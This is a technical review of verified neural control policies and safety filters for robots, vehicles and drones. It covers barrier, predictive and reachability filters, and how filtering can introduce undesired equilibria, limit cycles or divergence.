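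Some policies that had passed verification failed in later tests. A verified policy from the first stage of training, trained without noise, could not stabilise the cart-pole. Neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed its course in the manufacturer's more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer to a real machine. But the final policies had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of region size.

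Cao and colleagues' results give a further reason for doubt. They compared networks trained with an evolution strategy and with reinforcement learning, each with and without a fixed linear controller whose output is added to the network's. On the machines, they ran only the highest-scoring verified policy of each type. As in Curcio and colleagues' work, an evolved policy counted as verified if it met requirements for both safety and minimum reward over an enlarged region. A reinforcement learning policy only had to respect the safety limits when started from the initial region without added disturbances.

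| Policy | Cart-pole, 50 Hz | Cart-pole, 100 Hz | Quadrotor, 50 and 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved network | Stable | Stable | Completed the course |
| Evolved network with linear controller | Slight oscillation | Sustained oscillation | Crashed at both rates |
| Reinforcement learning | None passed verification | Severely unstable | None passed verification |
| Reinforcement learning with linear controller | Persistent oscillation | Stronger oscillation | None passed verification |

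In simulation, all ten evolved quadrotor policies with a linear controller passed verification, compared with seven of the ten without one. The policies with a linear controller also had larger verified regions on average and higher minimum rewards, and they did better in the manufacturer's simulator. Yet only the plain network could fly the real quadrotor without crashing. A larger verified region was therefore not a reliable sign of which policy would work on the real machine.

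Cao and colleagues blame model mismatch. The linear controller comes from an approximate model, and the network learns to correct its errors in the simulator, which differ from its errors on the real aircraft. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested only a few policies on two machines and did not vary the mismatch on the hardware.

### Measuring the gap

Engineers can try to measure model mismatch and design for it. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) do this in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* for the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random effects. At each point on a grid of states, and for every available input, they run the model once and the simulator many times for a single step. They fit a function $\gamma(x,u)$ to the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average,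 with extra terms to allow for sampling error and for states between grid points. The controller has to work for every average next state within $\gamma$ of the model's prediction.

The method was tested on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. An earlier controller, which ignored the simulator's randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point, while the new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. That result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

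The formal guarantee covers only the average trajectory, so it is weaker than the experiment suggests. In a corridor, the average path could run down the middle while individual runs hit the walls on either side. The published bound is also suspiciously large. It allows an average position error of about 0.11 m in a 0.01 s step, during which the robot can travel only 0.01 m at full speed. No controller could counteract an error of that size at every step, so the collision-free runs are better evidence than the stated guarantee of 95.95 per cent.

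The method treats the simulator as a close approximation of reality, but the quadrotor crashes show that a policy can do well in a detailed simulator and still fail on the machine. As future work, Sangeerth and colleagues propose measuring the gap directly with real-world data. This would be slower, since they ran their simulator 1,000 times for each combination of state and input, and a real robot would have to start each run from nearly the same state.

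## Safety filters that correct actions during operation

A safety filter sits between the nominal controller and the actuators. At every control step, it receives the measured state and the controller's proposed action. It passes that action on if it keeps the plant in the safe set, and otherwise substitutes a similar action that does. The nominal controller can be any network, because the guarantee concerns only the action that reaches the plant. The best-known design uses a barrier function.

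### One step of a barrier filter

Take a car approaching a stationary queue. The state is the distance $D$ to the last vehicle and the car's speed $v$, and the policy sets the acceleration $u$. Ames and colleagues use a minimum time gap as a barrier function for cruise control. With a gap of two seconds it is

$$h = D-2v .$$

The distance shrinks at the rate $v$, so $h$ changes at the rate $-v-2u$. More generally, barrier filters assume a plant of the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, in which $h$ changes at the rate $\nabla h\cdot(f+gu)$. The filter repeats four operations:

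1. Measure the state. Suppose $D$ is 40 m and $v$ is 15 m/s, so $h$ is 10 m.
2. Read the nominal action. Suppose the network proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s².
3. Check whether $\nabla h\cdot(f+gu)+\alpha(h)\ge 0$. With $\alpha(h)=\kappa h$ and $\kappa=1$ per second, the left-hand side is $-15-2+10=-7$, so the action fails.
4. Apply the nearest action that passes. Here that is braking at 2.5 m/s², which makes the left-hand side zero.

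Finding the nearest action is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h\cdot(f+gu)+\alpha(h)\ge0 .$$

With one constraint and no input limits, the solution is a formula. Let $c$ be the value found in the check and let $a=g^\top\nabla h$, which measures how strongly the input affects $h$. Then

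$$u^*=u_{\text{nom}}\ \text{ if } c\ge0,\qquad u^*=u_{\text{nom}}-\frac{c}{\|a\|^2}\,a\ \text{ if } c<0 .$$

For the car, $a=-2$ and $c=-7$, so the filter changes the acceleration to $1-3.5=-2.5$ m/s². The constant $\kappa$ determines how early the filter intervenes. In the same situation, the car would have to brake at 5 m/s² with $\kappa=0.5$, while the proposed acceleration would pass unchanged with $\kappa=2$.

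The condition keeps $h$ from becoming negative because

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\kappa t}h\big)=e^{\kappa t}\big(\dot h+\kappa h\big)\ge0 .$$

So $e^{\kappa t}h$ never falls below its starting value. The proof does not depend on the nominal policy, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. It does require an admissible action at every state in the safe set, a correct model, a correct state measurement and continuous updates.

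The input must also appear in the rate of change of $h$. If the barrier were $h=D$, its rate of change would be $-v$ whatever the policy did, so the filter could not correct anything. Ames and colleagues solve this by turning the barrier condition into a new barrier. For $h=D$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the condition is $-v+0.5D\ge0$, which is the two-second rule again. Some plants need this step repeated several times before the input appears, and the starting state must satisfy the condition from every step.

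### Actuator limits and the safe set

At the edge of the two-second rule, where $h=0$, the car must brake at $v/2$ or more to stop $h$ from falling. If the brakes can deliver at most 8 m/s², the car cannot do this above 16 m/s. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the queue, for example, it satisfies the rule but will violate it a moment later even under full braking.

A function qualifies as a *control barrier function* only if an admissible action satisfies the condition at every state of the safe set. Ames and colleagues describe a way to construct one. Choose an evasive manoeuvre, follow it from each state, and define the new $h$ as the lowest value that the original function reaches along the way. For full braking, this gives

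$$h=D-2v-\frac{(v-16)^2}{16}\quad\text{for } v>16,$$

and leaves $h=D-2v$ at lower speeds. At 30 m/s the safe set now starts 72.25 m from the queue instead of 60 m. Full braking always prevents this $h$ from falling, so the filter always has an admissible action.

Few plants allow such a simple formula. The alternative is to simulate the manoeuvre numerically, but the filter also needs the gradient of $h$, which takes more computation as the number of state variables grows.

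### Predictive filters

A predictive filter avoids the need for an explicit barrier by searching for a recovery plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, compute a sequence of $N$ inputs that meets these conditions:

- The first input is as close as possible to the nominal action.
- Every predicted state and input respects the constraints.
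- The last predicted state lies in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.

The filter applies only the first input of its plan, then plans again from the next measured state. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one, which is still valid, and then switches to the terminal controller. With an exact model, the plant therefore stays safe forever if the filter finds a plan at the first step.

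The safe set consists of all states from which a plan exists, so nobody has to compute it in advance. A shorter planning horizon makes this set smaller. If the terminal set for the car contains only states at rest, the car needs 3.75 seconds to reach it from 30 m/s. A filter that plans 2 seconds ahead would find no plan at that speed, however far away the queue is.

For a nonlinear plant, the planning problem is usually nonconvex, so a solver can be slow or fail to find a plan that exists. Model errors also accumulate along the prediction, so Wabersich and Zeilinger use a statistical model and tighten the constraints as the uncertainty grows, which gives safety with a chosen probability. They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting, starting with data only from near the hanging position. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*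 (2021) applies the idea to racing, where excessive caution increases lap times.

### Reachability filters

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from a function $\ell$ that is negative at forbidden states. It then calculates the best worst-case margin that any input can achieve:

$$V(x)=\max_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ \ell(x(t)).$$

The states with $V\ge0$ form the largest possible safe set. In the car example, full braking is the best available manoeuvre, so $V$ is the barrier function with the 72.25 m limit.

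The simplest filter of this kind leaves the nominal policy alone while $V>0$ and switches to the safest action at $V=0$. This is the least restrictive rule, but *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) notes that the switching can be abrupt. That paper instead accepts any action that retains at least a fraction $\beta$ of the margin the safest action would retain. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) smooths the behaviour at the boundary by choosing the safe action closest to the nominal one.

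Applying the safest action everywhere would be very conservative, because it never lets $V$ fall. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes control barrier-value functions as a compromise. These functions combine a reachability calculation with a barrier condition, so that $V$ may fall when the plant is far from the boundary.

The main obstacle is the offline calculation. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two state variables and a trillion for six.

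| | Barrier filter | Predictive filter | Reachability filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline work | Find a valid $h$ | Find a terminal set and its controller | Compute $V$ over the whole region |
| Work at each step | A formula or a small quadratic program | Trajectory optimisation, usually nonconvex | Evaluate $V$, then switch or solve a small program |
| Main source of conservatism | $h$ may cover only part of the largest safe set | Short horizon, small terminal set, tightened constraints | None from the set itself if $V$ is exact |

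*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three further methods, which check a fixed backup controller instead of optimising a plan.

### Learned barriers

A neural network can approximate $h$ or $V$ where a grid is too large. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn a barrier $B$ from recorded trajectories using the rule

$$B(x_t)=\min\big\{\ell(x_t),\ \max_u B(x_{t+1})\big\}.$$

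A state is only as safe as the worse of its present margin and its best possible successor. A constant function with a low enough value also satisfies this rule, so Tayal and colleagues add a discount factor to exclude it. The recordings do not show what untried actions would have done, and the training method avoids evaluating those actions. The resulting filter had far fewer violations than the methods they compared it with. But the safety proof assumes no learning error, and the filter still needs equations of motion when it runs.

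A verifier can remove the assumption about learning error. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* trains a small network to approximate $V$ for a fixed backup policy. An ensemble of decision trees enumerates whole regions where the network violates the safety conditions, and training draws counterexamples from those regions. The enumeration is used only to guide training, and a mixed-integer program then proves that the network satisfies the conditions.

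For a robot arm with six state variables, the certified set covered 70 per cent of the states from which the backup policy stayed safe for 100 steps. An earlier method, which finds counterexamples by gradient search, covered 49 per cent. The new method took 29 minutes on average, compared with 133 for the earlier one. For a pole on a cart, both methods covered about 45 per cent.

The same work used a certificate to filter the steering of a one-tenth-scale racing car. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, sensing errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, the results were:

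| Controller | Runs with a collision | Mean smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy | 5 of 5 | −0.07 m |
| Backup policy alone | 4 of 5 | −0.04 m |
| Nominal policy with filter | 0 of 5 | 0.68 m |

The filter intervened in 58 per cent of steps on average. It clearly helped, but after only five runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The real car also drove around six obstacles on an unfamiliar track.

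The backup policy collided four times, although the verifier had proved that the policy never leaves the certified set. The cars must have started outside that set or behaved differently from the verified model, which treats the free space on either side as constant. The filter also braked whenever the predicted state left the certified set, and the proof does not cover braking, so the proof alone cannot explain the filter's success.

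### Models learned from data

When the equations of motion come from data, engineers have to account for the model's error. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes either treating the error as a bounded disturbance or giving it a probability distribution. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron, 2026) shows how a margin based on measured errors can fail.

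One safety filter uses a Koopman model, which expands the state into a longer list of features that evolve almost linearly, so the filter remains a small quadratic program. It tightens the barrier condition by a margin that covered 95 per cent of the model's errors on held-out data. The margin still covered 94 to 96 per cent of errors on new flights by the policy that had collected the data, but as little as 3 per cent on flights by trained quadrotor policies.

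The collection policy had added too little random noise to its actions. Only about 3 per cent of the variation in the inputs was independent of the state, so the fitting procedure could not separate the effect of the motors from that of the state. For one of the four motors, the fitted effect on vertical speed had the wrong sign. Collecting data with much more noise raised median coverage on the quadrotors to between 88 and 96 per cent. Recalibrating the margin without refitting the model made the margin 5 to 13 times larger, which used up too much of the available thrust.

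Even with 95 per cent coverage, a run of 200 steps would have an average of ten errors outside the margin. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron therefore test the complete closed loop. They fix a list of margins in advance, from eight times the calibrated value down to zero, and test them in that order until one fails. Each test uses 300 new simulated episodes, and a margin passes if at most 8 of them are unsafe. With 95 per cent confidence, the last margin to pass has at most a 5 per cent risk of an unsafe episode.

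Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 passed, and each of these was unsafe in at most 4 per cent of 200 further episodes. The test also works for policies trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed on their own and 114 with a filter added.

The margin mattered more for policies that were often near a limit. The quadrotor policies trained with SAC were near a limit in at most 3 per cent of steps and passed with no margin. A simulated two-legged walker with a speed limit was near that limit in 69 per cent of steps. With the margin used at the end of training, 80 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. Larger margins reduced this to 0.1 per cent, but the average reward fell from 2,546 to 318 because the walker slowed down.

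The filter enforced only the constraints that had a barrier. On the two three-dimensional quadrotor tasks, the SAC policies never violated those constraints, but they broke other limits on speed, angle or rotation rate in 6.3 and 12.6 per cent of steps.

A quadrotor 5 per cent heavier than the model fell through its altitude floor in every three-dimensional episode, even when the filter used the simulator's own equations for the original mass. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron attribute the failures to the change in mass and the limited thrust, since the extra weight uses half of the available thrust range. The thrust limit cannot be the whole explanation, because larger margins, chosen by testing under a mixture of disturbances, cut the failure rate of heavy quadrotors from 100 per cent to between 0 and 16 per cent. In most episodes the motors were strong enough if the filter intervened sooner.

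Training with a filter can also fail. On the cart-pole tasks, the controller never learned in 4 of 10 runs. In one of those runs, the filter converted 55 per cent of the possible actions into a single action, so the learning algorithm could not tell them apart. Adding a small penalty on the filter's corrections fixed all four runs.

### Errors in the measured state

A filter evaluates $h$ at the estimated state $\hat x$, but the plant is at $x$. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, replace the zero on the right-hand side of the barrier condition with

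$$\gamma_1\|a\|+\gamma_2^2\|a\|^2 .$$

If the filtered policy has Lipschitz constant $L$, an estimation error of at most $\delta$ changes the action by at most $L\delta$ and $\dot h$ by at most $\|a\|L\delta$. The first term offsets this change if $\gamma_1\ge L\delta$. Otherwise, the guarantee applies only to an enlarged set that includes some unsafe states.

Large values of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ make the filter overcautious and can leave it with no admissible action. Daş and colleagues therefore adjust them during operation by calculating the filtered action at sampled states around the estimated state. The action could change more sharply between samples, so the adjusted guarantee is approximate. They tested the method outdoors on a tracked robot that estimates its position from a camera and inertial sensors.

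*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) studies much larger errors. Each simulation run has about 65 delivery drones flying fixed routes over a city. Once a second, a neural policy decides whether each drone slows down, speeds up or holds its speed. An adversary distorts the drones' satellite-based position readings by up to 60 m in each direction and their speed readings by up to 2 m/s, so that dangerous encounters look harmless. Two drones passing within 100 m of each other count as a near mid-air collision.

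Zongo and Wei compared two filters that both calculate the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with an assumed error. The action filter uses a barrier $h$ that combines separation and closing speed, and requires $h$ to keep at least 80 per cent of its value from one step to the next. This filter made no measurable difference to the number of near collisions, although an action satisfying the condition almost always existed.

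A valid barrier condition should have prevented most of these events, so some of its assumptions must have failed. The filter predicts the effect of changing one drone's speed by assuming that the other drone's speed stays constant, but every drone is adjusting its speed. The condition also requires only a gradual recovery if $h$ is already negative in the worst-case situation. Zongo and Wei offer another explanation, that the one-step corrections disrupted a policy that had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps.

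The observation filter instead gives the policy the worst-case situation as input and does not change the resulting action. Averaged over all levels of interference, this reduced near collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per run. Without interference, they rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per run, but with 100 runs per setting that is about two events versus eight, so the difference could be chance. The observation filter has no invariance proof of its own, because its safety depends on how the network responds.

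### When no action qualifies

The quadratic program has no solution if the actuators are too weak, two constraints require incompatible actions, or a safety margin is too large. The filter must still output an action in these cases. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists a fallback for failed optimisation among a filter's requirements, along with up-to-date state estimates and feasible corrective actions.

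One option is to allow constraint violations. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron add a slack variable to each constraint and penalise its size. If the penalty is high enough, the slack is zero whenever the original program has a solution. A positive slack means the guarantee does not hold for that step. Zongo and Wei similarly choose the action that violates the condition least.

Slack does not help if the filter cannot look far enough ahead. In one of Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's tasks, a robot runs along a corridor and has to turn before it can push itself away from a wall. The one-step filter needed slack in 10.6 per cent of steps, and 26 per cent of episodes were unsafe. An unfiltered policy trained with a penalty for violations was unsafe in 16 per cent of episodes. Increasing the filter's margin only increased the slack. A predictive filter with a long enough horizon could plan the turn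 and the push together.

A predictive filter's previous plan is a safe fallback only if the plant has followed the prediction. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point out that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the original problem is solvable. The plant may violate its constraints on the way.

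### Between two control updates

The proof that $h$ stays non-negative assumes that the filter updates continuously. Suppose $\kappa=10$ per second and the filter updates every 0.2 seconds. If $h$ is 1 m, the condition allows it to fall at 10 m/s. Holding that rate until the next update would take $h$ to −1 m.

Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, use the predicted value of $h$ at the next update instead of its present rate of change. Their condition is

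$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ h(x_k)-\gamma(h(x_k))+\delta,\qquad \delta\ge GMT,$$

where $\gamma(h)$ is never larger than $h$ on the safe set. $G$ is the largest gradient of $h$, $M$ is the greatest speed at which the state can move and $T$ is the time between updates. If $h(x_k)\ge0$, the condition makes $h(x_{k+1})$ at least $\delta$. During the interval, $h$ can differ from that final value by at most $GMT$, so it cannot be negative at any moment. Without the buffer $\delta$, the condition would protect the plant only at the updates themselves.

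The buffer can be large. For the car with $h=D-2v$, speeds up to 30 m/s, and acceleration or braking up to 8 m/s², the buffer is 6.9 m at 10 updates per second and 0.69 m at 100.

Tan and colleagues' example does not meet their buffer requirement. In it, a cart with acceleration limits of ±10 must keep its position below 10, with updates every 0.1 seconds. The formula requires a buffer of at least 1, but the simulation uses 0.01, so the theorem does not guarantee safety, although the simulated cart stayed safe. With a buffer of 1, a cart at rest at the position limit would need an acceleration of −200, which is beyond its limits.

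Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, derive a much smaller buffer by bounding the second derivative of $h$. If $|\ddot h|\le K$ between updates and $\alpha(h)=\kappa h$, the condition at each update is

$$\dot h\ \ge\ \frac{e^{-\kappa T}h-h}{T}+\tfrac12KT .$$

At time $t$ into the interval, $h$ is at least $h(x_k)+t\dot h-\tfrac12Kt^2$. This lower bound is a downward-curving parabola that is non-negative at both ends of the interval, so it is non-negative throughout. For the car, $\ddot h=-u$, which gives $K=8$ and a buffer of 0.04 m at 10 updates per second.

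### Safety without progress

A filtered plant can stay safe without approaching its target, like the rod that wobbles forever within its limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger state that their filter only has to keep the system safe and may control it poorly by any other measure. Milios and colleagues therefore add separate stability conditions to a predictive filter. Without these conditions, the filter's corrections can stall or divert a trajectory that the nominal policy would have brought to the target.

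## How a safety filter can undo certified stability

A Lyapunov proof for a nominal controller shows that $V$ falls along the nominal closed loop. A safety filter adds a correction $v$ to the controller's input, so $V$ now changes at the rate

$$\dot V=\nabla V\cdot\tilde f(x)+\nabla V\cdot g(x)\,v,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the velocity of the nominal loop. The proof makes the first term negative but places no bound on the second. The filter chooses $v$ from the barrier condition alone, so the second term can be positive and larger than the first. The proof therefore still applies only to trajectories on which the filter never acts.

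### The two-state example with a filter

The loop $\dot x_1=-x_1+4x_2$, $\dot x_2=-x_2$ is globally stable, but from $(-2,-1)$ it leaves the allowed set $h=x_1-x_2+1\ge0$. Suppose a barrier filter can push both states directly and without limits:

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+4x_2+v_1,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2+v_2 .$$

At $(-2,-1)$ the nominal velocity is $(-2,1)$, which points out of the set. The smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition is $(1.5,-1.5)$, so the state moves with velocity $(-0.5,-0.5)$, parallel to the boundary. The nominal term lowers $V$ at a rate of 5, but the correction raises it at a rate of 13.5.

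From then on the state slides along $h=0$, where both coordinates change at the rate $x_2+0.5$. The solution is

$$x_1=-1.5-0.5e^{t},\qquad x_2=-0.5-0.5e^{t}.$$

| Time | Distance from target, unfiltered | $h$, unfiltered | Distance from target, filtered | $h$, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 0 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.24 | −0.84 | 3.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 15.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 106 | 0 |

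The filter prevents the constraint violation that occurs in the unfiltered run, but the filtered run goes to infinity instead of converging. The filter's correction also grows, reaching about 211 by $t=5$, so a real actuator would hit its limit and the safety guarantee would fail too.

The filter has also created a new equilibrium, a state where the velocity is zero. At $(-1.5,-0.5)$ the nominal velocity is $(-0.5,0.5)$ and the correction cancels it exactly. With $s=x_1+x_2$ measuring position along the boundary, the motion near this point is

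$$\dot h=-\kappa h,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(s+2)=(s+2)-2h .$$

The eigenvalues are $-\kappa$ and 1, so the equilibrium is a saddle, which attracts states in one direction and repels them in another. On the boundary, states with $x_2$ above −0.5 return to the target, and states with $x_2$ below −0.5 diverge.

The filter can make a trajectory diverge even when it starts far from the boundary. If $\kappa=1$, the filter acts wherever $x_2<-\tfrac14$, and every trajectory that starts with $x_2<-0.5$ goes to infinity. This includes the trajectory from $(10,-1)$, where $h=12$. Without the filter, that trajectory would converge and $h$ would never drop below 0.9. The filter intervenes only because $h$ falls quickly at first, and with $\kappa=2$ it never intervenes on this trajectory. No value of $\kappa$ helps from $(-2,-1)$, where $h=0$, because $\kappa$ then drops out of the barrier condition.

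A different controller could be both safe and stable here. Setting $v_1=-4x_2$ and $v_2=0$ gives $\dot x=-x$, which moves the state in a straight line from $(-2,-1)$ to the target without leaving the allowed set. The filter does not find this solution because it minimises the current correction without accounting for the plant's future states.

### Where a filtered plant can stop

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give the general condition for such an equilibrium. They assume that the nominal controller makes the target globally stable and that the target lies inside the safe set. The filter minimises $v^\top Gv$, where the positive definite matrix $G$ sets the relative cost of correcting each input. When the filter acts,

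$$v=-\mu\,G^{-1}g^\top\nabla h \quad\text{with}\quad \mu<0 .$$

At an undesired equilibrium the filter must be acting, since the nominal loop stops only at the target. The barrier condition then holds with equality, $\dot h=-\alpha(h)$. But $\dot h=0$ at an equilibrium, so $h=0$ and the point lies on the boundary. Setting the total velocity $\tilde f+gv$ to zero gives

$$\tilde f(x)=\mu\,g\,G^{-1}g^\top\nabla h(x),\qquad h(x)=0,\qquad \mu<0 .$$

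If the filter can change every state variable directly and penalizes each change equally, the condition means the nominal velocity points straight out of the safe set. Otherwise, $G$ and the available inputs determine what counts as straight out. At $(-1.5,-0.5)$, $\nabla h=(1,-1)$ and the nominal velocity is $-0.5\,\nabla h$, so the condition holds with $\mu=-0.5$.

Replacing the barrier function with another for the same safe set does not move these points, because the two gradients have the same direction on the boundary and the change only rescales $\mu$. The condition does not involve $\alpha$ either. An engineer can therefore remove an undesired equilibrium only by changing the nominal controller, the weights $G$, the safe set or the form of the filter.

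### Traps, cycles and runaways

A saddle in the plane traps only the states on one curve. An asymptotically stable undesired equilibrium is worse because it traps a whole region. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, first demonstrated this. They studied a controller that combines both certificates in one program:

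$$\min_{u,\delta}\ \tfrac12\|u\|^2+\tfrac12p\,\delta^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot V+\gamma(V)\le\delta,\qquad \dot h+\alpha(h)\ge0 .$$

Only the Lyapunov condition has slack, with a penalty $p$, because the two conditions may conflict.

Their example is a robot that can move in any direction and has to reach the origin. A circular obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at $(0,3)$, and $V=3x_1^2+0.5x_2^2$. The graph of $V$ is a valley along the $x_2$ axis, with the obstacle on its floor. The robot descends to the floor, meets the obstacle at $(0,4.5)$ and stops, because going round it would mean climbing the side of the valley. Even a robot that starts well away from the obstacle, at $(4,4)$, does not reach the origin. A plain filter around the nominal controller $u=-\nabla V$ also has an equilibrium at $(0,4.5)$.

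If $\nabla V=c\,\nabla h$ at the point, the point is stable and attracts trajectories when $V$ curves upward more strongly than $c\,h$ along the boundary. In this example, the curvature of $V$ is 6 and that of $c\,h$ is 3, so the point is stable. The published theorem requires this inequality in every direction, which the example does not satisfy. But only the direction along the boundary matters, since the barrier condition already controls motion towards the boundary.

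An obstacle is not necessary for a trap. Mestres and colleagues confine a similar robot to a disc of radius 3.16 centred at $(0,2)$, with the nominal velocity

$$(-5x_1+8x_2,\;-2x_1+3x_2).$$

This nominal loop is globally stable. At $(3,3)$, on the edge of the disc, its velocity is $(9,3)$, which points straight out of the disc. Under the filter, $(3,3)$ becomes an asymptotically stable equilibrium, with a saddle nearby at about $(3.16,2.12)$.

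In the plane they can also count the undesired equilibria, provided that there are finitely many and each is either stable or a saddle:

- If the safe set is connected and bounded, the number is even, and half are saddles.
- If the unsafe set is a single bounded obstacle, the number is odd, with one more saddle than stable points.

A bounded obstacle always produces at least one undesired equilibrium. The reason is topological: some trajectories pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a continuous controller must have a trajectory between them that does neither. At best, the only undesired equilibrium is a saddle, which traps trajectories from almost no starting states. Mestres and colleagues show that a circular obstacle gives this result for a linear plant with two states and one input, if the barrier condition is strictly satisfiable everywhere in the safe set.

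A filtered loop can also have a limit cycle, a closed path that the state repeats indefinitely. In a three-dimensional example, Mestres and colleagues place a ball of radius 1 at $(2,0,0)$ in the path of a loop whose state spirals towards the $x_1$ axis while moving slowly along it to the origin. With the filter, the loop has a limit cycle on the far side of the ball, a circle of radius 0.92 at $x_1=2.4$. This cycle is unstable. A state on the surface inside the circle moves to $(3,0,0)$ and stays there, while one outside it goes around the ball. In two dimensions, a steep enough linear $\alpha$ rules out limit cycles if the unsafe set has finitely many separate parts.

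Runaways require an unbounded safe set, but adding constraints to prevent one can create an undesired stable equilibrium instead. In the two-state example, suppose the specification also requires $x_2\ge-5$. The filtered state from $(-2,-1)$ now slides to the corner at $(-6,-5)$, which is asymptotically stable, and stops there.

States get trapped more easily at corners than on smooth boundaries, because at a corner the nominal velocity can point anywhere between the two outward directions, whereas on a smooth boundary it must match a single direction. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) derives a condition of this kind for any number of overlapping constraints, covering both plain filters and combined programs.

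Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear plant with fewer inputs than states has a half-space safe set containing initial states from which the system diverges under any controller. The two-state example is not such a case, because the filter can act on both states.

### Adding a Lyapunov condition to the filter

The slack in the combined program weakens its stability guarantee. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) shows that the slack can create equilibria inside the safe set, away from its boundary. For the unstable plant $\dot x=x+u$ with $V=\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ and $\gamma(V)=V$, the state settles at a distance of $\sqrt{2/p}$ from the target, where $p$ is the penalty on the slack. Raising $p$ from 1 to 100 reduces this distance from 1.41 to 0.14, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

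They avoid this by first applying a stabilising nominal controller and then using the program only to choose a correction. The correction is zero near the target, so the target is locally asymptotically stable, and the interior equilibria disappear. The nominal controller must satisfy the Lyapunov condition without slack, which an offline proof can establish.

Equilibria can remain on the boundary. In the two-state example with $\gamma(V)=0.1V$, the result depends on the penalty $p$. With $p=0.01$, the run from $(-2,-1)$ no longer goes to infinity but gets stuck near $(-4.9,-3.9)$. With $p=1$, the boundary has no equilibrium, and the state moves slowly along it for about 14 time units before converging to the target.

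Raising the penalty $p$ does not always remove the unwanted equilibrium. If $\nabla V$ and $\nabla h$ point in the same direction there, the Lyapunov condition only pushes the plant harder against the boundary, and the barrier condition cancels the push. In an example from Tan and Dimarogonas, the obstacle is a circle of radius 2 centred at $(0,4)$, and a robot directly behind it gets stuck at $(0,6)$ for every value of $p$.

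Another approach is to rotate $V$ during operation. Reis and colleagues do this with an additional barrier condition that keeps $\nabla V$ and $\nabla h$ from lining up near the obstacle. In their simulations, every robot then reached the origin. But Tan and Dimarogonas point out that Reis and colleagues assume the enlarged program always has a solution.

*On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (Reis and Aguiar, 2024) instead looks for a $V$ that is compatible with the barriers, meaning that the target is the only stable equilibrium. It derives conditions for quadratic functions and certain classes of plant, including linear ones. Compatibility still permits unstable equilibria, and it restricts the choice of $V$, so a $V$ already certified for the nominal loop may not be compatible.

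### Tuning the filter

Mestres and colleagues prove that if the boundary of the safe set is bounded, a large enough $\kappa$ keeps all trajectories that start in a chosen bounded region bounded. With such a $\kappa$, the filter leaves the nominal controller unmodified for longer, but the system tolerates less delay and less time between updates. The result does not cover the two-state example because the boundary of its safe set is an infinite line.

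Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, completely classify loops with two states and one straight boundary. Let $z$ be the eigenvalue of the filtered motion along the boundary:

- If $z<0$, the target is globally exponentially stable for every $\kappa>0$.
- If $z=0$, every trajectory still converges, but not at a uniform exponential rate.
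- If $z>0$, the boundary contains a saddle and some trajectories do not converge.

The two-state example has $z=1$. Changing the filter's weights can change the sign. If correcting $x_2$ costs $r$ times as much as correcting $x_1$, then

$$z=\frac{3-r}{1+r}.$$

When $r \ge 3$, the undesired equilibrium disappears, and the run from $(-2,-1)$ converges without violating the constraint. But the corrections are then larger than necessary when measured with equal weights.

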